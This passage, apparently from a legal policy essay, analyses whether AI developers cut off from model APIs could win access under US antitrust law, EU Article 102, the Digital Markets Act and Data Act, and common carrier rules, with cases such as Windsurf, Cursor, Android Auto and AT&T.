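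In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg, of the federal district court in Washington, held that Facebook's general policy of refusing API access to competitors was legal. He considered withdrawing access from a particular app that already had it closer to *Aspen*. But the cut-offs in the complaints had all happened by 2013, too long ago for the injunctions that the FTC and the states wanted.

The states also argued that Facebook had imposed an illegal condition on developers. Antitrust law can bar a monopolist from requiring customers to avoid its rivals as a condition of supply. In April 2023 a federal appeals court held that this theory did not fit the states' allegations, because Facebook's rule limited what developers did on its own platform and left them free to build for other platforms. The court also held that the states had waited too long to challenge the acquisitions.

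In January 2022 Boasberg let the FTC proceed with revised claims about Facebook's acquisitions, but not with those about its API rules, which Facebook had dropped in 2018. No court has held a trial on whether cutting off Vine was illegal. The acquisition claims did go to trial, and in November 2025 Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

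A developer in a dispute with a model provider needs to sue quickly. It has a better chance of winning if the provider cut off access it already had than if the provider has a general rule against supplying competitors. It may also need to show that the provider is still dominant at trial, which would be hard in the model market, where the leader may change before a lawsuit ends.

### The MCI test applied to foundation models

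If a company that makes a coding agent lost access to a leading model and sued under the essential facilities doctrine, the result would depend heavily on how the court defined the market. The market could include every capable model, only frontier models, or all models good enough for coding agents.

**Control by a monopolist.** In *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023), a collection of essays from Competition Policy International, the antitrust lawyer John Taladay writes that proof of monopoly power typically requires a market share above 70 percent. Courts almost never find it below 50 percent. No provider comes close to these shares in a market that includes every capable model, many of which have open weights. According to Menlo Ventures' 2025 figures, Anthropic has 40 percent of API spending, about 45 percent if only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count as frontier suppliers, and 54 percent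 in coding. If a court accepted an investor's estimate, the coding share might be enough for a lawsuit to proceed.

**Inability to duplicate the facility.** If any capable model counts as a substitute, the developer can run an open-weight one. A startup cannot train a frontier model, but it has little need to if another provider will sell it access to one. As Taladay notes, the Ninth Circuit considers a facility essential only if controlling it gives a company the power to eliminate competition in the dependent market. Cursor competed with Claude Code and Codex while using models from several companies, so no single provider clearly had that power. A developer could prove this element more easily if only one model could do long programming tasks reliably, or if every provider with such a model refused to supply the developer. SpaceX would find it harder to prove than a startup would, because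 it trains its own models, much as MCI built its own long-distance lines.

**Denial of access.** A complete refusal meets this element under any of the definitions. Windsurf's situation was less clear because it could still buy some Claude capacity from other hosts. Poor service can also be enough, at least in some courts. The Seventh Circuit upheld a finding that AT&T had deliberately given MCI inefficient connections. *Trinko* has since made such claims harder to win.

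A provider with thousands of API customers can usually supply one more. It has a stronger argument that access is infeasible if it is short of chips or if the model is dangerous. Anthropic could have said in April 2026 that it had no safe way to sell Claude Mythos Preview to every coding company, but that defense weakened once it began selling the same programming abilities with safeguards.

| Element | All capable models | Frontier models | Models good enough for coding agents |
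|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | No | Probably not | Possible, on 2025 figures |
| Cannot duplicate | No | Yes for a startup, but it can buy from others | Depends on the substitutes for long tasks |
| Denial | If the provider refuses | If the provider refuses | If the provider refuses |
| Feasible | Usually | Disputed for restricted models | Usually, if there is capacity |

The developer has its best chance in the coding market, but even there it would probably lose on the first two elements. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, a law review article, criticizes the test as circular, because a court has to believe that a facility is essential before it can apply the elements that are supposed to establish that it is. Choosing the market creates the same problem. A judge who thinks that coding tools need Claude will define a narrow market, in which Claude will then look essential.

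A developer could also argue that its provider has locked it in. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), a case about photocopier repairs, the Supreme Court held that a single brand can sometimes be a market of its own. A law firm's guide for software platforms, *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers’ Relationships*, explains that a plaintiff must usually show that something kept customers from realizing how their first choice would limit their later ones. A developer would struggle to show this if its contract openly allowed the provider to suspend service and change the terms, but would find it easier if the provider had promised to remain neutral and developers had relied on that promise.

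### Windsurf and the Aspen exception

Windsurf's loss of direct access to Claude in June 2025 fits *Aspen* better than *Trinko* in several ways. Anthropic sold the same models to other coding tools, had supplied Windsurf voluntarily, and stopped even though Windsurf was willing to pay. No law had created the arrangement, and no regulator was supervising it.

It is less clear that Anthropic gave up any revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Windsurf would have paid $3 million a month for the capacity. If Anthropic sold all of it to other customers at the same price, it gave up no revenue. If a third of the capacity stood idle, it gave up $1 million a month. The invoices and server records for those weeks would therefore be better evidence than Anthropic's public statements.

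The shortage of computing power that Anthropic cited is a legitimate business reason if it was real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Windsurf in particular. A jury might see Anthropic's unwillingness to supply OpenAI, Windsurf's expected owner, as a plan to weaken a competitor or as an ordinary reluctance to help one, which is usually legal.

The ski company in *Aspen* refused to sell tickets even at the retail price. Anthropic, by contrast, still served Windsurf's users through their own accounts and soon restored direct supply. Windsurf's biggest problem would have been proving monopoly power. The ski company owned three of the four mountains, while Anthropic competed with several other providers whose models Windsurf already offered. Windsurf would probably have lost for that reason, even if a court had found Anthropic's conduct unfair.

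### Whether courts should revive a duty to deal

Hovenkamp (2022) argues in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* that courts have made refusal-to-deal cases almost impossible to win because they treat two different problems, primary and secondary refusals, as one. Suppose a company has the only satellites that bring fast internet to rural areas. In a primary refusal, it won't let other internet companies use the satellites to compete with its internet service. In a secondary refusal, it sells internet access but blocks other companies' telephone apps so that customers have to use its own.

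Hovenkamp would allow primary refusals unless another body of law, such as patent law or regulation, required sharing. The company might never have launched the satellites if it had expected to share them with direct competitors. A secondary refusal is more like tying, in which a monopolist makes customers who want one product also take another. Ending it would leave the satellite monopoly intact and only stop the company from extending that monopoly to telephone apps. Hovenkamp would therefore make secondary refusals illegal when they shut rivals out of a significant part of the second market. He argues that courts could do this without contradicting the Supreme Court.

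A dominant provider would be making a secondary refusal if it refused to supply an independent coding tool because it sold one itself, and a primary refusal if it refused to let a competing laboratory train on its model's outputs. The two can overlap because many AI companies are both customers and rival laboratories. If Anthropic had cut off Windsurf before OpenAI agreed to buy it, that would have been mainly a secondary refusal. After the agreement, Anthropic also had reason to fear that a rival laboratory would learn from Claude. Cursor raised the same problem after SpaceX bought it. A court using Hovenkamp's approach could order the provider to supply the coding tool and forbid the tool's owner to train on the outputs, but someone would have to check that the owner complied.

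Taladay objects that forced sharing takes part of an owner's property to benefit companies that never invested in it. He also thinks the essential facilities doctrine is too unstable to guide a major part of the economy. The investment argument can apply to secondary refusals too. If a provider counts on the extra profit from its own coding tool to help pay for training, a duty to supply rivals makes the next model less profitable. Hovenkamp is right that the provider would keep its monopoly over the model, but that monopoly would be worth less.

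How much this matters depends on how the provider makes its money. A company that already sells most of its output through an API would lose little by continuing to supply a rival at the published price. It would lose more if a court also made it give the rival the same speed, features and early access as its own product. Judges could enforce a duty to keep supplying fairly easily, by checking only whether the provider was still selling on its usual terms. Enforcing equal treatment would involve them in the kind of daily decisions that worried the Court in *Trinko*. Hovenkamp admits that remedies are harder to design for secondary refusals than for ordinary tying but thinks the difficulty is rarely decisive. That seems right for a complete cut-off, but less so for a complaint about slow service.

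Another contributor to the same collection, the law professor Thomas Nachbar, thinks the idea of an essential facility works better as a remedy than as a reason for finding a company liable. A court would first have to find that the company had harmed competition in some other way, and could then order it to share. In the Google search case, a federal judge first found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, then ordered it in September 2025 to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. But the judge based liability on Google's exclusive distribution deals, and a provider that simply stopped selling to a coding tool might have made no such deals.

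### State law and recent US action

Developers can also bring claims under state law. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unfair business practices as well as illegal ones. *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers’ Relationships* explains that a practice can be unfair if it violates the "policy or spirit" of the antitrust laws. In *Epic Games v. Apple*, the maker of Fortnite lost its federal antitrust claims in 2021 but won under the California law. The court ordered Apple to stop barring developers from telling users about other ways to pay.

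Companies that sue under the law can ask a court to stop a practice or return money, but they can't recover ordinary damages such as lost sales. California courts may also be reluctant to call a refusal to deal unfair when federal law clearly allows it, and an arbitration clause may keep the dispute out of court.

Even so, a fast temporary order can help a startup more than damages years later. In 2012 PeopleBrowsr, a company that analyzed Twitter posts, won a temporary order from a California court that stopped Twitter from cutting off its access to the full feed of posts. The two companies settled the next year, and PeopleBrowsr kept the feed until the end of 2013. Most developers could move to another model if they had that much time.

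None of the model cut-offs of 2025 and 2026 described earlier led to a US court ruling on refusal to deal, and the FTC's staff study of cloud partnerships did not assess whether the partnerships were legal. xAI's August 2025 lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI concerned ChatGPT's exclusive place in the iPhone's software, so it was about a chatbot maker's access to users rather than a developer's access to a model.

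*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that antitrust enforcement will not be enough on its own, because courts act after the harm, one case at a time, and can take years. In the Facebook litigation, almost eight years passed between the Vine cut-off and the FTC's lawsuit, and another five before the trial judgment. Providers keep most models on sale for far less time than that.

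## Access to indispensable inputs in EU law

A developer that loses access to a model has a stronger case under EU law than under US law if it can show that the provider is dominant. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Dominance itself is legal, as monopoly is in the United States. But the EU courts hold that a dominant company has a special responsibility not to distort competition, so conduct that is lawful for a smaller rival may be unlawful for a dominant company. The European Commission enforces Article 102 and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. National competition authorities and courts also apply the article.

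### When a company has to share what it built

Three broadcasters in Ireland and the United Kingdom each published a weekly guide to their own programs. They used copyright to stop an Irish publisher, Magill, from putting all the listings in one magazine. In 1995 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld a Commission order requiring them to license the listings. The Court found that nobody else had the information, viewers wanted a combined guide that the broadcasters didn't offer, and the broadcasters had no good reason to refuse.

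The Court set a stricter limit in *Bronner* (1998). Bronner published an Austrian newspaper with less than 4 percent of national circulation and wanted to pay a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver it to homes. The Court held that home delivery was not indispensable, because newspapers could also reach readers through shops, kiosks and the mail. Bronner also could not rely on being too small to build its own delivery network. It would have had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for newspapers with a circulation like Mediaprint's. By that standard, a startup cannot prove that a frontier model is indispensable by showing that it can't afford to train one, since several larger companies have trained comparable models.

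*IMS Health* (2004) concerned a copyrighted map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting drug sales. Pharmaceutical companies had grown used to the map, and a rival data supplier said these companies would not buy data organized any other way. The Court told the German judges to consider how much these customers had helped design the map and what it would cost them to change. Switching costs can therefore help make an input indispensable, but the costs that mattered were those of the rival's potential customers. The nearest equivalent for a coding tool would be if programmers refused to use it without a particular model.

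In 2007 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld an order requiring Microsoft to give competing makers of server software the information their products needed to work with Windows. Those competitors were still in business, but the court thought it enough that Microsoft's refusal to share the information risked eliminating effective competition. It also accepted that a refusal can be abusive if it holds back technical development, even without proof that it blocked a particular new product.

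Under these cases, a company has to share an input that it built for itself only if the input is indispensable, refusing to share it could eliminate all effective competition from the company requesting it, and the refusal has no objective justification. If the input is intellectual property, the duty applies only if the refusal also holds back technical development. A developer that can choose among several capable models would nearly always fail to show that any one of them is indispensable.

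### Android Auto

Google's Android Auto shows apps from a driver's phone on the car's screen. In September 2018 the energy company Enel asked Google to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. As Arnold & Porter (2025) recount, Google first replied that it supported only media and messaging apps from other companies. When Enel insisted, Google cited security concerns and the cost of developing a new template, the standard design that developers use to adapt an app to Android Auto. Enel complained to the Italian competition authority, which fined Google more than €102 million in 2021.

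Google had a strong argument under *Bronner*. It pointed out that drivers were using JuicePass more and more without Android Auto (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025). The Italian authority had answered that drivers had no other convenient and safe way to use the app while driving. *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, a talk by a director in the Commission's legal service, describes this answer as an attempt to "fit" the *Bronner* criteria (Castillo de la Torre, 2025).

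On February 25, 2025, the Court of Justice held that the authority did not need to meet those criteria. Its press release, *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position to ensure that* (2025), explains that requiring indispensability protects a company's property, freedom of contract and incentive to invest. These interests don't justify the strict test when a dominant company has developed a platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". Refusing access to such a platform can be abusive if access would make an app more attractive to consumers and the refusal could hinder competition, even if the app and its competitors keep growing.

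The Court held that where no suitable template existed, Google could refuse to create one only if doing so would compromise the security or integrity of Android Auto, or was technically impossible for some other reason. Otherwise Google had to develop the template within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate fee. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) points out that a dominant platform may therefore have to create something that does not yet exist. Italy's highest administrative court later upheld the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law.

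### Model APIs as platforms built for others

A model API is a good example of a platform built for others to use. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documentation and software kits for developers and sell access to anyone who accepts their terms and is in a supported country. Both companies also train their models for their own products, but the Court's rule covers any platform that a company did not develop *solely* for itself.

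Access to a model differs from access to Android Auto in two important ways. JuicePass worked without Android Auto, whereas a coding tool cannot work without some model, so losing access can do it more harm. Supplying a model also costs more, because the provider needs chips for every request, while Google would have had to develop a template only once. This difference in cost affects what the provider may charge and whether it can cite a shortage as a defence, but it does not mean that the provider built the API only for itself.

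The case is harder if the provider has never sold the model and uses it only in its own coding tool, because it can then argue that the *Bronner* conditions apply. A developer could reply that the API is the platform and the new model is only its latest addition. The Court has not decided this question. If the provider is right, EU law creates the same awkward incentive to keep a model private as *Trinko* does. OpenAI could not have used the *Bronner* argument for Astra, because it sold Astra to the public while withholding it from Cursor.

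### The Commission's 2026 Guidelines

On September 3, 2026, the Commission adopted its first full guidelines on when dominant companies unlawfully exclude competitors, which took effect in October. The Commission can depart from them if it gives reasons, and they don't bind the courts. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026), a 2024 draft would have presumed harm from five kinds of conduct, but the Commission partly abandoned this approach after heavy criticism. The law firm Freshfields still argues that the final version concentrates on judgments that make enforcement easier, so it is not a neutral summary of the case law.

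The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) treat a market share of 50 percent or more, held for a sustained period, as evidence in itself of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances. Dominance is generally unlikely below 40 percent but still possible, for example if customers generally depend on the company or if its competitors face serious capacity limits. Between 40 and 50 percent, the number and strength of competitors matter most.

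Other parts of the Guidelines help both sides in a dispute over models. A provider can argue that high market shares may be short-lived in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles. A developer can reply that data, computing power, large upfront investments and lock-in make it harder for competitors to enter or grow. The provider might then argue that large customers such as GitHub have enough bargaining power to protect themselves, but bargaining power that protects only some customers may not rule out dominance over the rest.

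Fine-tuning could lead the Commission to define a narrower market. It sometimes treats products that work only with a particular brand of equipment, such as ink cartridges for one make of printer, as a separate after-market. Similarly, a developer that has paid a provider to fine-tune a model can run that version only on the provider's service. The provider would not be dominant over these customers if customers could compare lifetime costs before choosing a provider, were likely to do so, and enough of them would turn to other providers soon enough if it exploited existing customers. Developers can't easily estimate lifetime costs when a provider may change its prices or retire the model. However, the Commission usually has a relatively durable product in mind when it defines after-markets, and a model that lasts a year may not qualify.

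Once it has established dominance, the Commission applies different tests to different kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | What the Commission must show | Example from the model market |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to supply an input built solely for the company's own use | The input is indispensable, and the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the company that wants it | A provider keeps a model for its own coding tool |
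| Other restrictions on access | The conduct departs from competition on the merits and could exclude or hinder competitors | A provider stops selling a model to one coding tool |
| Self-preferencing (favoring one's own product in another market) | The same as for other restrictions on access | A provider serves its own coding tool faster than API customers |

An input that a company built solely for its own use normally isn't indispensable if competitors have a substitute, even a less advantageous one. Other restrictions on access can be unlawful even if the input isn't indispensable, though they are more likely to exclude competitors if the input is important to them.

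The European Commission gives several examples of access restrictions that may be abusive. A dominant company may not cut off an existing customer that competes with it further down the supply chain, if the customer follows regular commercial practice and places ordinary orders. This rule comes from a 1974 judgment against Commercial Solvents, which made a raw material for a tuberculosis drug. When its Italian subsidiary began making the drug, Commercial Solvents refused to keep supplying Zoja, an established maker of it. Zoja's position is much like that of a coding tool whose model provider has launched its own coding tool. The Commission's other examples include breaking a contract that limits the company's freedom to deny access, and imposing unfair conditions that degrade or delay access. A model provider could impose such a condition by setting a very low rate limit.

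The Guidelines contain no general ban on self-preferencing. Self-preferencing is more likely to be abusive if competitors can't replace the business they get through the dominant company, or if that company led them to expect neutrality or openness and then secretly favored itself. A dominant provider's promises of neutrality could therefore be used as evidence of abuse.

The Court of Justice made such cases easier for the Commission in its Google Android judgment of July 2, 2026, which upheld a €4.1 billion fine. Google had required phone makers to install its search and browser apps if they wanted its app store. *Google Android, the Final Chapter* (Batchelor, Terra and Leshev, 2026) explains that the Commission has to show that conduct departs from competition on the merits and can exclude competitors, but not that it has excluded them. The Commission must prove a causal link, but it need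 not reconstruct how the market would have developed without the conduct. It also doesn't always have to ask whether an equally efficient competitor could have survived, a test the Court thought made little sense in markets where network effects and other barriers make entry practically impossible.

A coding tool would therefore not always have to prove that it was as efficient as Claude Code. But models have weaker network effects than phone platforms, since a developer doesn't choose Claude because other developers use it. So a provider could argue that the test still makes sense in its market. The Court also counted lawful agreements as part of the context that strengthened the harm. In a case about models, the Commission could similarly consider cheap subscriptions that work only in the provider's own coding tool, even if they were legal on their own.

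### Safety and capacity as justifications

A dominant provider that restricts access must prove that the restriction is justified and goes no further than necessary. The European Commission does not accept vague claims or reasons based only on the company's commercial interests. A provider may protect the security of its own service and defend itself against unfair competition or unfair trade practices. It could therefore close an account that had been used to copy its model through distillation. If it only suspected that a customer's new owner would copy the model, it would have to explain why monitoring or stricter contract terms were not enough.

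Product safety and network safety can also justify a restriction, but the aim must be genuine and objectively defined. The Commission looks for a basis in legislation, soft law (official guidance and other non-binding rules), or impartial standards. A provider's own safety policy might not qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models could help a provider justify a restriction, because providers that sign its safety chapter promise to assess and reduce serious risks, including cyberattacks.

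The EU courts distrust dominant companies that act as safety regulators. Hilti, which made nail guns, argued that it was justified in keeping other companies' nails out of its tools because those nails were dangerous. In 1991 the EU court replied that public authorities existed to deal with dangerous products and that Hilti should have gone to them. A model provider that restricts who may use a dangerous ability of its model is in a different position, because it is controlling its own product. Even so, the provider would struggle to defend banning a developer from using the model for ordinary programming if it considered the same model safe enough to sell to everyone else.

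The Guidelines don't list a general shortage of capacity among their examples of objective necessity. They come closest when they allow a company to protect itself against unusual orders, and when they take account of the time and staff it needs to make its product work with another. A 1978 judgment of the Court of Justice is more useful. During the 1973 oil crisis, BP cut its deliveries to an occasional Dutch customer much more sharply than those to its regular customers, and the Court held that it could put the regular ones first. A provider short of chips could probably do the same. It would have a weaker defense if it reduced most customers' limits by 10 percent but cut nearly all access for an established customer that competed with it.

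### A provider with a 40 percent share

Menlo Ventures estimated Anthropic's share of API spending in 2025 at 40 percent. The estimate covers American companies, so the Commission would need its own figures for Europe or the world, depending on how it defined the market.

The power of a provider with a market share of about 40 percent would depend on whether other providers could supply the developers who wanted to leave, with good enough models and in sufficient volume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider sells 40 of the 100 units of computing that developers buy. Each unit sells for €1.00 and costs €0.50 to supply, so the provider earns €20. If it raises its price by 10 percent and developers move ten units of their purchases to competitors, its profit falls to €18. But if competitors have spare capacity for only four of those units, the provider still sells 36 and its profit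 rises to €21.60.

Windsurf would have had a reasonable case under EU law if it could have shown that Anthropic was dominant in 2025. It was an existing customer, it competed with Claude Code, and it was willing to pay for ordinary use. The Commission would not have had to show that Claude was indispensable or that Windsurf was about to fail. Anthropic would have had to justify the cut-off, and its general reluctance to supply OpenAI would probably not have been enough. A US court might have rejected the claim even if Anthropic had been a monopolist. The EU claim might well have failed on dominance, because Windsurf and its competitors could buy Gemini and other capable models. Cursor would have had even more difficulty with a claim against OpenAI, which had a smaller share of the market and handled little of Cursor's traffic.

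Some national laws protect developers locked in to a non-dominant provider more than EU law does. EU law allows member states to set stricter rules for companies acting alone. Germany, for example, also restricts a non-dominant company if particular customers depend on it because they have no sufficient and reasonable alternative. A developer that had spent two years tuning its product to one model might qualify for this protection even if the provider had only 20 percent of the market. It would still have to show that switching providers was unreasonable and not merely expensive.

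### How quickly the Commission can act

Enel waited almost six and a half years from its first request to the Court's judgment in Android Auto. The Commission can act sooner by imposing interim measures, temporary orders that apply while it investigates. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* explains that the Commission must first find an apparent infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

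In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI assistants, which would have left its own chatbot as the only one on the service. In March 2026 it let competitors back in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee as bad as the ban (Gazette.ie, *Meta's AI rivals must have WhatsApp access*). On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The order will last until the Commission's investigation ends or until June 2029 (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta objected that companies as large as OpenAI would now get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for.

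The legal theory is the one from Android Auto, since the Commission's provisional view is that Meta closed infrastructure it had developed for others and previously opened to them. An analysis summarized by PYMNTS nevertheless predicts that the final decision will depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to competing assistants. That would be surprising after Android Auto, unless Meta can show that it did not build the service for this kind of use. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion. A model provider might have more success with a similar argument, because answering prompts uses far more computing power than delivering messages.

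Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it, and the court has not yet ruled. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, but the court can suspend it. In 2001 the court suspended the Commission's interim order in the IMS Health dispute, and the Commission then imposed no interim measures until 2019. Ribera (2026), the commissioner responsible for competition, hopes to decide the WhatsApp case before the three years are up.

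The Commission took nearly eight months from Meta's change of terms to its order. Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures in December 2025, after about two months. Either would be too slow for a startup that loses its main model with less than a week's notice, as Windsurf did. The Italian timetable would have fitted within the roughly two and a half months that OpenAI first gave Cursor. The WhatsApp order was simple to write because the Commission could tell Meta to go back to its earlier terms. It could similarly order a model provider to restore access that a developer had lost at a published price. A developer complaining of slow service would need measurements of the service it had received before.

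### The Digital Markets Act and the Data Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties in advance on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, so the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm in each case. It covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, messaging services, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Foundation models are not on the list, and adding them would require new legislation. A chatbot could qualify as a virtual assistant or a search engine, but that alone would not require its provider to sell developers access to the underlying model. The Commission used Article 102 against Meta even though WhatsApp is already a covered service.

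The Act could reach models indirectly through the clouds that host them. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. A gatekeeper may not use private data generated by its business customers to compete with them, so designation would give a developer on Bedrock some protection against Amazon. It would not require Anthropic or OpenAI to keep offering their models there.

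The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to help the customer move its data and other digital assets to a competitor. From January 12, 2027, the provider may not charge for this. If a model API counts as a data processing service under the Act, which seems likely but is not settled, a developer could use these rights to move its stored prompts and examples elsewhere. It probably could not take a fine-tuned model, because the Act protects the provider's trade secrets.

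As Constantin noted, these rights don't help customers whom a provider drops, because they begin only when the customer decides to switch. They would have helped Cursor move its data away from OpenAI, but could not have made OpenAI keep supplying Cursor. Another part of the Act comes closer to doing so, by presuming that a contract term is unfair if one company imposes it and it lets that company terminate at unreasonably short notice, taking into account whether the other side can find a comparable service. But this protection covers terms about access to data and its use, so a developer would have to persuade a court that a contract for a model's answers falls within it.

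## Common carrier duties from railways to the internet

A developer that sues under competition law usually has to show that its provider is dominant. Common carrier law doesn't always require this. A common carrier is a business that must serve everyone who can pay, on reasonable and equal terms. Yoo (2018), in *Common Carriage's Domain*, notes that governments have often imposed this duty on businesses without a monopoly, such as taxis, inns and trucking companies.

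### The carrier's bargain

According to Yoo, a common carrier must serve customers who make a reasonable request, treat them alike, and charge prices that a regulator can review. In return, governments have sometimes given carriers legal privileges. Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas (2021), in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia Univ*, mentions licenses that make it harder for others to compete, and immunity from certain lawsuits. The immunity covers harm that the cargo does to other people, but a carrier that lost or damaged a customer's goods traditionally had to pay even if it had been careful.

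In 1348 an English royal court held a ferryman liable for killing a customer's mare by overloading his boat on the Humber. Ray's *Off the Rails* traces the carrier's duty of care back to this case. The duty to serve came later, and by 1694 an English court had held a carrier liable for refusing to take someone's goods. Innkeepers had a similar duty. In 1835 a court rejected an innkeeper's excuse that a traveler had arrived after midnight on a Sunday. The judge reasoned that travelers need an inn most when they arrive late.

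Ray finds two reasons for common carrier duties. Some businesses offered to carry people or goods for the general public, whose safety then depended on them. Others accepted a special power from the government, such as a legal monopoly or the right to take private land, and owed the public fair service in exchange. Railways did both, but a model provider does not obviously do either, so on this account it would become a common carrier only if a legislature made it one. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, doubts that common carriage is a coherent field. The individual rules are easier to judge because each dealt with a particular abuse.

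### Railways

In 1885 the Cleveland and Marietta, a small Ohio railway, charged the independent oilman George Rice 35 cents to carry a barrel of oil and charged Standard Oil 10 cents. It also secretly paid Standard Oil 25 cents of every 35 that Rice paid, so Standard Oil made money whenever its competitor shipped a barrel. A federal judge stopped the arrangement, but large shippers across the country were getting secret rebates.

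The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 made railways the first industry subject to federal regulation, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. The Act barred railways from using rebates or special rates to charge one customer more than another for "a like and contemporaneous service" under substantially similar conditions. Railways had to publish their rates, and a new Interstate Commerce Commission heard complaints.

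Courts then had to decide which customers were alike. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Baltimore & O. R. Co* (1890), the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of Ohio considered a railway that charged two cents a mile per person for groups of ten and three cents for single passengers. The court allowed this volume discount because anyone could buy the group ticket and the single fare was reasonable.

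The commission was weak at first. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that it could not set future rates, and rebates continued. A 1903 law made it easier to punish shippers who took rebates. In 1907 a judge fined Standard Oil's Indiana company $29.24 million, or $20,000 for each of 1,462 carloads, but an appeals court threw out the fine.

Many railways also wanted to end rebates, which their largest customers were forcing on them. Sage American History's *The Sherman Anti-Trust Act* notes that railway owners accepted the 1887 law as the only way to stop ruinous competition. A railway that has to publish its prices and charge everyone the same can't secretly undercut its competitors. Yoo quotes the economist Paul MacAvoy's conclusion that in a market run by a cartel, a rigid ban on discrimination "provides the means for effective cartel control". The rule that protected Rice could therefore also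 keep prices high for everyone.

In 1906 Congress let the commission set maximum rates. According to Chest of Books' *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued*, railways also had to give 30 days' notice of a rate change, up from ten. To deal with railways that owned coal mines and competed with the independent mines along their tracks, Congress barred railways from carrying across state lines any goods they had produced or owned, except timber and supplies for their own use. But in 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry coal for a mining company in which it merely held shares. Railways could therefore keep their mines by putting them in separate companies, and the government spent years in court trying to undo these arrangements.

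The commission gradually gained control over minimum rates, mergers and the closing of lines. When trucks began to take the most profitable freight, railways could not respond quickly, and the largest one in the Northeast, Penn Central, went bankrupt in 1970. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 freed most rates and let railways sign confidential contracts with individual customers, which the 1887 law was meant to prevent. Average freight rates fell by more than 40 percent after inflation over the next two decades. Deregulation caused much of the decline, although a shift toward long, cheap coal hauls also lowered the average. The 1980 act still lets customers with no good alternative challenge a rate that exceeds 180 percent of the railway's variable cost.

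### The telephone network and computers

AT&T used to prohibit customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its telephone network, arguing that the equipment could cause damage. Thomas Carter had sold about 3,500 Carterfones, which connected a two-way radio to an ordinary telephone. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the device did no harm and struck down AT&T's ban.

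AT&T then made customers rent a protective device from it before they could connect anyone else's equipment. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with published technical standards, and customers could plug in anything that met them. Answering machines, fax machines and modems from many manufacturers followed. AT&T's safety argument had some merit, since a badly made device could have harmed the network. The standards dealt with that risk without letting AT&T decide which competitors' devices were safe, but the FCC took most of a decade to put them in place.

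The FCC also worried that telephone companies would favor their own data-processing businesses over others that depended on the same lines. It developed its response in three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Tim Wu, the law professor who coined the term net neutrality, calls this response the "first net neutrality rules".

In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required all but the smallest telephone companies to sell data processing through separate companies with their own staff, equipment and accounts. An earlier antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of that business. In 1980 the FCC distinguished basic service, which only moves a customer's information, from enhanced service, which processes or stores it. AT&T had to sell basic service to everyone on equal terms and could sell enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary.

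Separation made favoritism easier to see, because the subsidiary had to buy its lines on the same published terms as its competitors. But it also kept a telephone company from combining the two services when that would have been cheaper or better. In 1986 the FCC decided that this drawback outweighed the benefit, and it let telephone companies recombine the businesses if they gave competitors comparable connections. A federal appeals court twice found that the FCC had not justified this change, partly because it was unclear that the new rules would prevent discrimination.

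These rules helped independent internet providers, which reached their customers over ordinary telephone lines. The FCC also exempted them from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid. The economists Thomas Downes and Shane Greenstein found that by 1998 more than 90 percent of Americans could reach at least seven internet providers with a local call. It also helped that many Americans already paid nothing extra for local calls and that the web had created huge demand. Most of these providers lost their customers when people moved to broadband, and the FCC didn't make cable and telephone companies share their broadband lines on the same terms.

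### Equal access to long distance

AT&T's long-distance competitors, such as MCI, depended on its local networks. Yoo describes complaints about slow connections for new subscribers and about how many digits competitors' customers had to dial. MCI customers often had to enter more than 20 digits, compared with 11 for AT&T customers. The economist Gerald Faulhaber wrote that the connection between local and long-distance service allowed "a thousand ways" to hamper a competitor.

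The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company agreed to a settlement that took effect in January 1984. AT&T gave up its local networks, which became seven independent regional companies. The regional companies had to give every long-distance company connections of equal type, quality and price, and they could not sell most long-distance service themselves. Customers chose a long-distance company once, and they dialed the same number of digits whichever one they chose. Federal judge Harold Greene supervised the settlement until 1996.

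AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to about 55 percent a decade later. Prices also fell steeply, but partly because regulators cut the fees for using local networks.

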